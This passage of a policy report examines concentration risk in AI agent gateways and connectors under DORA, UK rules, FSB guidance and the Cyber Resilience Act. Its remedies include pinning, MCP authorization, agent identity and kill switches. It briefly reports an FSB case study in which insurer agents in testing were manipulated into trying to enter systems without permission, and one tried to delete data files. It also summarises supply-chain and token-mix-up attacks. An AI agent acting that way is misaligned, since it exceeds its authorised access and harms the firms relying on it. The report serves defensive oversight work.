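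DORA requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for ICT services. Suppose a bank rents a hosted gateway for an agent that investigates missing payments. The bank records the gateway company's name and official identification number, the service and the business function it supports. If that function is critical or important, the bank also records how soon the function must be running again after a failure, whether the bank has an alternative supplier in mind, and how hard the current one would be to replace, on a short scale from easy to impossible. A supervisor can't tell from the entry whether the bank has ever tried to switch.

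For critical or important functions, the register also lists the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service and gives their place in the supply chain. These would normally include the gateway company's cloud provider.

A bank can have many suppliers and still depend on one company. In a foreword to *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), Bryan Zhang writes that varied direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. If three banks rent gateways from three vendors, and all three vendors check logins through one identity service, each bank's register has only one entry for that service. Only someone who combines the three registers can see that an outage of that service could stop all three banks. Zhang adds that no single firm or jurisdiction can fully assess such dependencies.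 The paper covers developments up to late October 2026 and is not a statement of DFSA policy.

The information can also get lost inside the bank. According to Shelby, model-risk staff and AI committees usually handle the rules on safe and fair AI, while other teams handle continuity of service, and the two groups rarely share a register. An AI committee might check the payments agent's accuracy and approve it without anyone telling the continuity team that the agent depends on a gateway.

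### From registers to a list of critical providers

Firms send their registers to national supervisors, who pass them on to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. These authorities combine the registers and decide which suppliers are critical to the EU's financial system. DORA gives them four criteria:

- how badly a large failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of the firms it serves
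- how important those firms are themselves
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier is to replace

The third criterion makes the law useful against indirect dependencies, since a company can qualify without a direct contract with any bank.

The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, data-centre and telecoms operators such as Equinix and Orange, and suppliers of software, data and consultancy such as SAP, Bloomberg and Accenture. None of them mainly supplies agent frameworks or gateways. The list doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare, whose network failed on the day the list came out. The criteria concern services to financial firms, and much of Cloudflare's traffic has nothing to do with finance, so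 its absence doesn't prove the criteria wrong.

The list was also based on registers that described contracts as they stood on 31 March 2025, more than seven months earlier. The authorities have to update the list every year, which is slow for software whose use can change within months.

Once a company is on the list, one of the three authorities can inspect it, demand information and recommend changes. The company can refuse a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can then tell financial firms to stop using the service.

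The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury designates suppliers based on whether their failure would threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. In November 2024, the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators published rules that apply directly to designated suppliers. These companies must map their own supply chains, test their recovery plans and report serious incidents to the regulators and their customers.

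But these duties apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any, and in July Shelby could cite only commentators who expected large AI and cloud providers to be among those chosen. South Africa is at an earlier stage. Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance* reports that the country's financial regulators published a discussion paper on 1 December 2026 that suggests creating a category of systemically important AI service providers, with comments due by late February.

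The UK's rules for financial firms are more developed. Each firm must identify its important services, set the maximum tolerable disruption to each, list the resources each one needs, and show that it can stay within those limits in a severe but plausible scenario. The Financial Conduct Authority is keeping to this approach for AI. It published examples of good practice in October 2026 but added no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. One advantage of starting from services rather than contracts is that the list of resources can include software in the orchestration layer that nobody bought.

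### Software that comes without a contract

If the bank stops renting its gateway and installs the free LiteLLM library on its own servers, it still depends on the same kind of software but has no contract for it, so the gateway no longer appears in the register that goes to the EU authorities. The UK Treasury can't designate it either, because it designates suppliers of services, and in this case no one is supplying a service. Both regimes are even less able to cover a volunteer who publishes a connector on PyPI.

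Detailed rules under DORA require firms to track the third-party libraries, including open-source ones, in ICT services that support critical or important functions. A bank should therefore know which libraries those services use. But the register it submits doesn't include this information, so the EU authorities can't count how many banks have the same library.

A library inside a vendor's product is even harder to trace. The register lists the vendor and its important subcontractors, but the library's developers are not subcontractors. If three gateway vendors embed the same routing library, as in the earlier concentration example, the combined registers would show three unrelated suppliers.

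All of this concerns financial firms, so DORA doesn't apply to the furniture maker's invoice agent. Its bank is covered, but the bank receives only payment orders and has no reason to know which gateway its customer uses. Ten thousand manufacturers could depend on one gateway to pay their suppliers without that dependence appearing in any financial register. The EU has separate cybersecurity rules for sectors such as energy, health and transport, but a typical furniture company falls outside those too.

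### The Financial Stability Board's advice

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of the G20's financial authorities, named dependence on a few suppliers as one of the main ways AI could increase systemic risk. Its October 2025 report examined how authorities can monitor AI adoption. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), the FSB drew on a survey of member authorities, interviews, public information and talks with outside parties, and looked closely at reliance on a small number of providers.

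Plenitude Consulting's *FSB Releases Follow-Up Report on AI in Finance* (2025) lists the obstacles that authorities reported: inconsistent definitions of AI, limited data and difficulty judging how critical an AI service is. Inconsistent definitions could make any count of gateways unreliable. If one bank classifies its gateway as AI and another classifies the same product as networking software, a supervisor who counts only AI services will miss the second bank.

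On 15 October 2026 the FSB followed this with 12 practices for financial firms. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises the twelfth as managing dependencies on external AI providers, taking into account performance, transparency, data quality, supply-chain concentration and business continuity. A bank that followed this practice would ask its gateway vendor which cloud and identity services the vendor uses, and would have a plan for losing that vendor.

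The final report also covers agents in more detail than the June draft did. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the report's warning that agents acting outside their limits could cause "disruption to connected systems", and its observation that agents' capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools". So an inventory can go out of date when someone adds a connector, even if the bank has signed no contract and changed no model. One of the report's case studies describes a large life insurer whose agents, during testing, could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

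The practices are voluntary, and the industry wants them to stay that way. In July, GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB for a principles-based approach. The FSB had already said, in slides for a July event titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that it did not intend to set an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach. The industry still had reason to worry, because non-binding advice of this kind is likely to influence how supervisors behave, as Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* noted of the draft.

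The objection to prescriptive rules is reasonable for technology, since a rule written in 2026 about how to build a gateway could be useless by 2028. It is weaker for data, because supervisors can add up dependencies only if every firm describes them in the same way. DORA's register is useful because it prescribes codes and categories.

Advice addressed to firms has a second problem, which is that banks may all choose the same fallback even if every one of them follows the twelfth practice. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the draft by Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution".

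### AI law, product law and the duty to report incidents

The "systemic risk" category in the EU's AI Act covers only the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must assess its dangers, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents. A gateway or connector passes text and commands along and involves no such training, so it falls outside the category even if thousands of companies rely on it.

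The act does apply to some suppliers of tools through its rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. A company that builds a high-risk system must agree in writing with its component suppliers on what information they will provide. The act exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so this requirement would not cover LangChain's library, just as DORA does not. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

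Shelby says the gap exists because the AI Act is meant to make systems safe, fair and transparent, while DORA and the UK rules are meant to keep services running.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products that contain software, suits this connecting software better. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code into a product or its users' systems, and LiteLLM's second compromise on 21 October broadly fits that description.

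It is less certain whether the duty applied to LiteLLM. The act covers software supplied in the course of business, but not free software that nobody makes money from. LiteLLM's developers sell services around a free library, so the answer may depend on how closely the services and the library are connected. Foundations and similar bodies that look after free software have lighter duties. The act mostly doesn't cover online services sold without a product.

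The table applies these laws to a bank in the EU, with the UK regime for comparison.

| Part of the layer | DORA's register of contracts | UK designation | AI Act's systemic-risk duties | Cyber Resilience Act reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted gateway that the bank rents | Yes | Possible | No | Usually not, unless it is part of a product |
| Free gateway library that the bank installs | No | No | No | Only if someone supplies it as a business, with lighter duties for foundations |
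| Free library inside a vendor's product | Names the vendor only | Vendor only | No | The vendor reports for its own product |
| A volunteer's free connector | No | No | No | No |

Reporting can't do much to stop a malicious release. After LiteLLM's October compromise, attackers were testing stolen credentials within hours, well before a 24-hour reporting deadline. An early warning could still have helped victims who had not yet replaced their keys. Requiring manufacturers to report also doesn't help when the manufacturer is the attacker, as with the fake Postmark connector.

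Financial firms have separate reporting duties under DORA. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If thirty banks report trouble on the same morning and all name one supplier, the supervisor has good evidence of a common shock within hours. But if the fault is in a library used in several vendors' products, the banks will name different suppliers, and someone will have to work out what those suppliers share.

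The Cyber Resilience Act also gives authorities a way to find such shared libraries in advance. Manufacturers must provide a machine-readable list of at least the main components of their software. The national authorities that enforce the act can jointly decide to study how much the EU depends on particular components, especially open-source ones, and can collect these lists to do so. They would share only anonymised totals with one another. A study of gateways and agent platforms could show how many products contain the same library, whether or not anyone had a contract for it.

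### How insurers count losses with one cause

Insurers want the same information because of accumulation risk, the danger of many claims from one cause. The summary of the July 2026 paper by Trout and colleagues names three sources of it in AI:

- single points of failure
- concentration in the supply chain
- failures that emerge when many agents interact

The first two can produce a common shock. The third covers contagion and agents that act together. The experiments and simulations discussed earlier suggest that the evidence on these is thinner.

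Trout and colleagues argue that insurers already carry much of this risk without pricing it. Most of it is "silent coverage", in which an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The furniture maker might have a cyber policy from 2022 that pays for losses from computer failure. If its invoice agent stops, the insurer may owe money even though it never asked about AI agents and so has no record of which gateway the furniture maker uses or how many other customers use the same one.

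The paper recommends that insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) track their AI exposure across all their policies. The Council of Lloyd's, which governs the London insurance market, would do the same for the whole market. The paper also calls for catastrophe scenarios, which insurers have long used for hurricanes and earthquakes. For a hurricane, a modeller takes a storm of a given strength and route, maps which insured buildings are in its path and adds up the damage. There is no equivalent map for a gateway. The modeller would need to know which policyholders send requests through it, how long each could manage without it and what each policy pays.

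Contract wording can affect an insurer's losses as much as the failure itself does. Suppose a two-day gateway outage costs an insurer £50,000 for each of 4,000 customers, or £200 million in all, and its reinsurer covers the cost of any single event above £20 million. If the contract treats the outage as one event, the insurer pays £20 million and the reinsurer pays £180 million. If it treats each customer's loss as a separate event, no event reaches £20 million and the insurer pays the full £200 million. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider defining in the contract when multiple losses count as one event.

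Claims records are a poor early warning. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. With a 12-hour wait, the 38-minute OpenRouter outage would produce no claims, however many companies it stopped. An insurer that relied on claims would conclude that gateways are harmless until one failed for a day. This is a good argument for the shared incident database the paper also proposes. For less serious cases, the paper suggests anonymous voluntary reports to the US standards agency NIST, modelled on the scheme through which pilots report near misses to NASA.

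However, the paper also advises insurers to exclude accumulation risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from the failure of a model provider. Exclusions protect the insurer but leave the loss with the furniture maker. An insurer that excludes gateway failures also has little reason to ask about gateways.

Insurers could make a crisis worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. In the paper's worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage wipes out several trillion dollars of economic output because it sets off both a slowdown and such a withdrawal. The paper compares this to the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when a lack of terrorism insurance held up construction and flights. The mechanism is believable, but these are round numbers for an extreme case, and the lead author works for a company whose business is insuring AI agents. His co-authors include people from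 large insurers and AI developers, though according to the paper, being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

### Forty-eight hours without a gateway

Stress tests are the most direct way to combine scattered records into a view of the whole system. Bank supervisors use them to see how banks would cope with a recession, and the Bank of England has run similar tests for cyberattacks. A test of the orchestration layer could simulate a 48-hour outage of one widely used hosted gateway.

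This is longer than any technical outage described so far, but security shutdowns can last even longer, as Drift's did. The most realistic version of the test therefore begins with a break-in. At nine on a Thursday morning, the day before many companies pay wages, the gateway's operator discovers that somebody has copied its customers' keys. It shuts down the service and tells customers to replace their keys.

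Each firm would supply the following data for every important service.

| Data from each firm | Use in the test |
|---|---|
| Whether the service uses the gateway, directly or inside a vendor's product | Finds who is affected |
| Tasks and money handled per hour | Measures how much stops |
| How long the service can stop before it causes serious harm | Sets the deadline |
| The fallback, when the firm last tested it and how long switching takes | Shows which firms could recover in time |
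| The fallback's own cloud, model and identity suppliers, and whether it uses the same keys | Finds fallbacks that would fail too |
| Staff who can do the work by hand, and how much they can do in a day | Estimates the backlog |

In the first round, each firm works out its own results. Suppose 400 firms use the gateway. Of these, 280 plan to switch to the same rival, 80 would do the work by hand and 40 have no plan. According to these plans, 360 firms, or 90%, would carry on.

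The supervisor then adds up the plans and asks the rival how many new customers it could take at short notice. If it can take 100, the other 180 are stuck and only 45% of the firms carry on, even though no individual firm made a mistake in its answer. In a second round, the supervisor tells firms about the shortage and asks what they would do instead. This round is the main reason to hold a joint test, since a firm working alone would stop after the first.

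The second round should also cover firms that act before the operator does. Zhang warns in the DFSA paper that defensive actions that protect individual institutions can amplify disruption when combined. If rumours of a break-in reach the banks before the shutdown, each may sensibly disconnect from the gateway, and they then lose the service even if the rumours are false. Some may also cut off the rival in case it has the same flaw.

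Service takes more than 48 hours to return to normal. If a firm's agents usually make 600 payments a day and its staff can make 200 by hand, the firm is 800 payments behind after two working days without its agents. If its agents can then run at one and a half times their usual rate, they make 900 payments a day, but 600 of those are new. The backlog therefore shrinks by 300 a day and takes almost three more days to clear, by which time the last supplier in the queue has waited nearly a working week.

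A test limited to financial firms would miss the furniture maker and most companies like it. The supervisor could fill part of the gap by asking the gateway's operator how many customers it has in each industry. The operator knows who sends requests but not what they are for, so the supervisor would also need to ask customers, who know what the agent does but may not know that it uses the gateway. Surveying a sample of these customers might be enough to match the requests to their uses, and it would cost much less than surveying every company in the country.

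### Cost, confidentiality and what a map gives away

Such records are hard to keep accurately. In 2024, before DORA applied, the EU authorities ran a rehearsal in which about a thousand firms filled in the register. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 automatic checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many of the errors were probably easy to fix. These registers listed contracts, which firms already have on file. A list of every library in every agent would be harder to keep, because it would be far longer and would change every week.

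Supervisors can keep the cost down by asking firms for less. A bank with 300 agents may have only ten that support a service people would miss within two days, and it could leave the others out of the stress test. Software can list components automatically, so most of the cost comes from work that needs judgement, mainly deciding which service depends on which agent and how long that service can be down. Smaller firms may find even that difficult. South Africa's regulators note that, outside the largest banks, most firms using AI depend entirely on vendors for important functions and can't see how the models behave.

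Firms also have commercial reasons not to disclose their dependencies. A competitor who saw a bank's register would learn which suppliers it uses, and news that the bank has no fallback could frighten its customers. Vendors have similar worries about their customer lists. DORA binds the authorities to professional secrecy, and they publish only the names of critical suppliers. These problems are manageable inside one country or the EU, but harder for a gateway with customers in fifty countries, because no authority has a right to see all the records.

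The most serious objection is that a map of dependencies would help attackers by showing them which component to compromise to reach the most companies. The LiteLLM thefts suggest that attackers know the value of a popular package. Much of the information is already public, though. FutureSearch counted the packages that depend on LiteLLM from PyPI's own records, and anyone can search the internet for exposed gateways. Attackers would gain most from the unpublished details, such as which banks have no working fallback, how long each can survive and who holds whose keys.

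Supervisors can keep the names of widely used components in an ordinary database and put banks' stress test answers in a separate one, which they delete once they have the totals. Nobody needs a central record of keys or of the exact version of each library that each bank runs, and a central list of versions would soon be out of date. When the next malicious release appears, the supervisor could ask every bank whether it has installed that version and request an answer within two hours. Banks would need good inventories to reply in time. After Log4Shell, many companies needed weeks to find the affected software.

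## Technical standards and designs that limit a shared failure

An inventory helps a bank find a malicious release it has already installed. Other measures can keep the release out or make stolen keys less useful. Each works against only some failures, and a few make others more likely.

### Pinned versions, delays and signatures

A developer can pin a package by naming the exact version to install. A lock file pins every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and records a hash of each one, a short string calculated from the file's contents. The installer recalculates the hash and refuses any file that doesn't match, so an attacker can't get new contents installed under an old version number. But a lock file protects only its own project, not separate software such as the connector through which the FutureSearch engineer got the malware.

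A pin also keeps every flaw in the old version until somebody changes the pin. A fixed wait before each update is a compromise, and judging by the incidents described earlier, one day looks better than PyPI's suggested three. PyPI took less than four hours to block each malicious release of LiteLLM and telnyx, while attackers took about 36 hours to start exploiting the LiteLLM database flaw. A one-day wait would have avoided all of these. Four incidents are little evidence, though, and the fake Postmark connector copied emails for about a week before anyone noticed, which is longer than either wait.

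Suppose 1,000 companies each install new versions at a random time within five days of release. If a release is malicious and PyPI blocks it after two and a half hours, about 21 companies install it. If the release instead fixes a flaw that attackers begin to exploit after 36 hours, about 700 companies are still exposed when the attacks start. Ideally, companies would install security fixes immediately and delay other releases, but an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so it is safer to skip the wait only when an independent vulnerability database confirms the flaw.

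Banks have the same dilemma. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that firms have to patch quickly but that patching can itself disrupt services, as the CrowdStrike update did. She added that AI is uncovering many more flaws to patch. If AI tools cut the attackers' time from 36 hours to six, waiting a day to patch would be too long.

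A digital signature lets an installer check whether a file came from the project's own release process. In March the attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI, so an installer that required a signature from LiteLLM's build server would have rejected those files. The same check would have missed the October attack, because the attackers used two engineers' tokens to take over the release process itself. A physical security key that each engineer has to touch might have stopped them. Signing also adds a shared component, because many free projects sign through one public service, Sigstore, and an outage there could delay an urgent fix.

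An inventory of components shortens the search for affected systems after an attack, though it does not prevent one. Most inventories list packages and versions, but after a theft a company also needs to know which keys each machine could read, because it has to replace them. Records of what ran can fill some gaps in an outdated inventory. The July 2026 revision of MCP standardises the labels for these records, so that a company can follow one tool call from the host through the connector to the services behind it.

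### Credentials that open less, for less time

If malicious code or an intruder gets in, the damage depends on what the stolen credentials can do. MCP's current authorization rules, finalized on 28 July 2026, are a good example of how far a specification can limit that damage.

When an agent's host contacts a connector without a token, the connector rejects the request and lists the permissions it needs. The host then sends the user to an authorization server, which asks for the user's consent and issues a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the host to state which connector the token is for, and each connector to reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious calendar connector therefore can't use a token it receives to access the accounting connector. Its companion page, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), also forbids a connector to pass the token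 on to a service it calls, so the connector must obtain a separate token for that service.

The rules on permissions are looser. A host should start with the permissions the connector specifies and request more when it needs them, but each new request should include the old permissions so that earlier tasks keep working. An agent that reads invoices in the morning and corrects a supplier's bank details at noon may keep both permissions all afternoon. If the connector refuses a request without specifying permissions, the host should ask for everything on the connector's published list. Developers are supposed to keep that list to a minimum, and the protection depends on whether they do.

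MCP's authorization rules don't cover some of the largest risks. Authorization is optional, and the rules don't apply to connectors that the host starts on its own machine through stdio. Those connectors take their credentials from the machine's environment, which malware usually searches first. Short-lived access tokens are only recommended. Authorization servers must replace refresh tokens after each use, but only for "public" clients, such as desktop programs, that can't keep a secret. That requirement would normally not cover a vendor that stores tokens on its own servers, as Drift did.

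The July revision added a check against mix-up attacks, which matter more when a single agent uses many connectors. In a mix-up attack, a criminal who runs one authorization server tricks the host into sending it a login code that a legitimate server issued. The host must now compare the server name in the reply with the one it recorded at the start, and stop if they differ. But authorization servers don't yet have to include their name, and if a server has never announced that it does, the host continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory later.

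Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that companies have used all of these ideas in ordinary login systems for years. That is reassuring, since older methods have had more testing. Tigera, which sells network security, writes in *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) that the specification still leaves each user to handle the agent's own identity, the delegation of authority, permission checks on each request, and audit records.

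The drawback of short-lived tokens is that agents soon stop working if the service that issues the tokens fails, as in the identity outages described earlier. In a 38-minute failure, 63% of agents with one-hour tokens would lose access. Eight-hour tokens would reduce that to 8%, but a thief could use a stolen token for an average of four hours instead of half an hour. The furniture maker could reasonably choose short tokens for the payment connector and longer ones for the connector that searches old orders.

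### Separate customers and separate fallbacks

The operator of a shared service can limit a failure by dividing its customers. Suppose a gateway runs on eight machines, and one customer sends a request that crashes every machine that handles it. If all customers use all eight machines, retrying the request can bring down the whole service. If the operator divides the machines into four fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers lose service. The operator can do better by giving each customer a random pair. There are 28 possible pairs, so only about 1 customer in 28 has the same pair and loses both machines. Amazon's engineers call this method shuffle sharding.

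The method doesn't help when every machine depends on the same database, as OpenRouter's did in February. It also doesn't protect a shared store of tokens. The vendor can protect the store by encrypting each customer's tokens with a separate key, preferably one the customer controls. An intruder who copies the store then can't read it, although one who takes over the vendor's running program can still request the keys. A customer that controls its key can see those requests and withdraw the key.

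Customers need similar separation between their main system and its fallback. The earlier gateway example assumed that the two fail independently. If two gateways are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each gateway's downtime comes from a library that both contain, they are down together for at least 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year, which is 100 times as long. A customer comparing the two brands would see no sign of the shared library. If that library is malicious, switching to the fallback gives no protection, because the fallback contains it too.

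The best way to find dependencies between a backup and the main component is to switch off the main component on an ordinary working day and see what stops. A company might discover that it logs in to its backup gateway through the main one. Learning this is worth a few late invoices. A clerk using the bank's website shares little software with either gateway, but this fallback also needs practice.

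Breeden asked whether the most important financial firms should have to go further, perhaps with completely separate backup systems or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. A rebuild works only if the firm has clean copies of its software, because a backup made after a malicious update would restore the malware too. She also raised the idea of letting one institution take over another's basic functions, citing Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme as an example. This could help when a firm has no working system left, but it would require common formats and a way for one bank to reach another's records, which would be a new shared component and an attractive target.

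### What a common protocol changes

Switching suppliers is easier when the old and new ones follow the same specification. With a shared specification, 20 agent products and 300 tools need only 320 implementations, one for each product and tool, instead of the 6,000 separate links they could otherwise need. If a host fails, its users can move to another and keep their connectors, though they may have to log in again.

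The same arrangement lets a design flaw reach all 320. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month, after a fourfold increase in 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but a mistake in MCP would now almost certainly spread widely.

Under the July revision, each request contains everything a machine needs to handle it, so if a connector runs on several machines and one fails, another can take over. Previously, such a connector gave each host a session number, and later requests had to reach the same machine or one that shared its records. A connector that still has to remember something, such as a half-filled order, can give the model a reference number to repeat in its next call. Models can confuse two numbers, so the connector should check that each one belongs to the user who sent it.

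But the revision also contained changes that could break existing products. Model Context Protocol (2026) gave developers about ten weeks to test a fixed draft before the final version. If popular hosts drop an old version together, unmaintained connectors can stop working for everyone at once. To avoid repeating such a break, the maintainers now require at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it. This is good for stability but slow if the feature turns out to be dangerous.

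Each change to the standard must also have a matching test before it becomes final. These tests can catch a software kit that departs from the specification, but not a flaw in the specification itself, because a product that implements the flaw as written will pass.

Anthropic gave up sole ownership of MCP in December 2025, when it contributed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new fund under the Linux Foundation, which supports many free software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, the fund's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers still make the technical decisions. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, reported in *AAIF's First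 Quarter Success Story* that another 97 companies joined in February 2026.

Moving MCP to the foundation makes it less likely that one company's failure or change of plan will leave the protocol's users without support. But the protocol is still just as widely shared, and the foundation can't force anyone to update a connector. The move may also make it less clear who is responsible for repairs. In April 2026, OX Security told Anthropic to fix the stdio design, although the protocol had been in the foundation for four months.

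### The MCP registry

The project also runs an official registry of public connectors. It opened as a preview in September 2025 and was still in preview in July 2026, and the working group's plan gave no date for a full launch. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that each entry gives a connector's name and where to find it, such as a package on npm, and that the registry doesn't hold the connector's code.

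To publish under a name in the registry, a developer has to prove control of the matching web domain or GitHub account. This would have stopped the fake Postmark connector's developer from listing it under Postmark's own domain. The developer could still have listed it under their own GitHub name with "postmark-mcp" at the end, which a hurried user might have accepted. The registry leaves security scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Users can report malicious connectors, and Model Context Protocol (2025) said maintainers could then remove the entries, but removal doesn't delete copies already on users' machines.

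The registry is a new shared component, but an outage would probably do little harm. Hosts are meant to query marketplaces instead of the registry, and marketplaces keep their own copies of its entries, which they might refresh once an hour. Agents with installed connectors would be unaffected. A break-in would be worse, because an intruder could point a trusted name to a malicious package and the marketplaces would copy the change. The group that runs the registry aims for 99.9% availability, but keeping the entries correct is harder.

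### Identifying agents

A bank that receives a payment order with a valid token may not know whether a clerk, an agent or a thief sent it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents to deal with this. One is an identifier for each agent, linked to the person or company responsible for it and to facts that others can check, such as whether the agent has passed a safety test. Others include separate channels for agents' traffic, ways for people to step in, and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions much as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

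Identifiers could slow contagion. If the furniture maker discovers that its agent has been hijacked, it could cancel the agent's identifier, and the hinge maker's agent would refuse further messages from it. But the identifier remains valid until somebody notices the hijacking. Separate channels would let an operator block agents without blocking people. Rollbacks would help with wrong payments but not with stolen data.

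These measures need somebody to issue identifiers and publish a list of the cancelled ones. An attacker could break into the issuer, as has happened with website certificates, which prove to a browser that a site is genuine. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, which also disrupted the Dutch government websites that relied on it. Agents would also need a rule for when they can't reach the list of cancelled identifiers. If they accept messages anyway, an attacker can keep using a cancelled identifier by blocking access to the list. If they refuse, an outage of the list stops them all.

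NIST, the US standards agency, is working on agent identity but has no finished standard for it. In February 2026 it started an initiative that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. It also published a concept paper on agent identity and accepted comments on it until April (NIST, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports more than 600 responses.

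NIST staff and a colleague from the research organisation MITRE used these responses to write ten principles, which appeared in October as Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but in mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, was still asking for comments and described the draft project plan as a future step. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use the term.)

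In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. These guidelines also apply to the layer's credential stores.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, released its first list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes compromised supply chains, abuse of identity and privileges, insecure messages between agents, and cascading failures. It is a useful checklist for developers, but it has no entry devoted to ordinary outages, and a company can't get a certificate for following it.

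| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | New shared component |
|---|---|---|
| EU's DORA and Cyber Resilience Act | Binding law for the firms and products covered; most duties under the second start in December 2027 | The authorities' databases |
| MCP's authorization rules | Final but optional | An authorization server, if many connectors use the same one |
| MCP registry | Preview, voluntary | The registry |
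| NIST's token guidelines | Final, voluntary for companies | None |
| NIST's ten principles for agent identity | Early guidance, voluntary | Possibly a common identity service |
| NIST's practice guide on agent identity | Planned | Too early to tell |
| OWASP's list of agentic risks | Published, voluntary | None |
| Chan and colleagues' agent identifiers | Research proposal | Issuers and the list of cancelled identifiers |

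Insurers could make voluntary standards almost compulsory. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards. They want industry bodies to write standards for agents that are as specific as those of Underwriters Laboratories, and suggest that insurers might refuse cover to companies that haven't passed an audit against them. This could spread good practice faster than legislation. But if the easiest way to pass is to buy the same approved gateway as everyone else, insurers will have increased their own accumulation risk, which is the risk that one failure leads to many claims at once.

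### Limits and stop controls

Even a properly identified agent can make thousands of wrong payments before anyone reacts. The simplest defence is a limit where the harm would occur. Suppose banks let each company's agents pay at most £20,000 a day to new accounts without a clerk's approval. A thief with the tokens of 500 companies could then take at most £10 million on the first day. Banks already process every payment, so the limit adds no new component. It would delay some genuine payments, especially at the end of the month.

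Gateways can slow agents too. The July revision of MCP requires remote requests to carry the names of the operation and the tool in a header, a label that a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. An operator could use this to restrict calls to payment tools during an incident while letting searches continue. But if a popular gateway applies the same limit everywhere, thousands of agents may stop and resume at the same time. In Kohli's simulation, varied settings worked better than uniform ones.

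Stopping all agents through a central control is quicker than asking each company to act, but the control is also a single point of failure. If agents run until they receive a stop signal, an outage or an attacker can block the signal and leave them running. If they run only while they receive permission to continue, the same outage stops every agent. Anyone who steals access to the control can also switch off the agents of thousands of companies.

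Requiring two of three independent operators to agree before stopping agents reduces both false stops and failures to stop. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance per year of sending a false stop, and a 5% chance of being unable to send a real one when it is needed. The two-of-three rule lowers these chances to at most 0.03% and about 0.7%. The operators would need separate software and staff, and agreement would take longer than a single operator's decision. Even a correct stop can interrupt agents between making a payment and recording it, so a good control would let them finish or cancel the current step first.

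Breeden raised the same problem for financial markets, asking whether they need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She didn't propose a design. The Bank of England is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents lead them to act as a herd. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

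Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers that respond to prices. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the main share index during the day normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These rules apply no matter who is selling. The falls of 1% to 2% that agents caused in Kohli's main simulation wouldn't trigger them unless other sellers joined in. A breaker aimed at faulty AI could act earlier, but it would need reliable identifiers to distinguish agents' orders from others, and somebody would have to decide, while prices were still falling, that the models were faulty.

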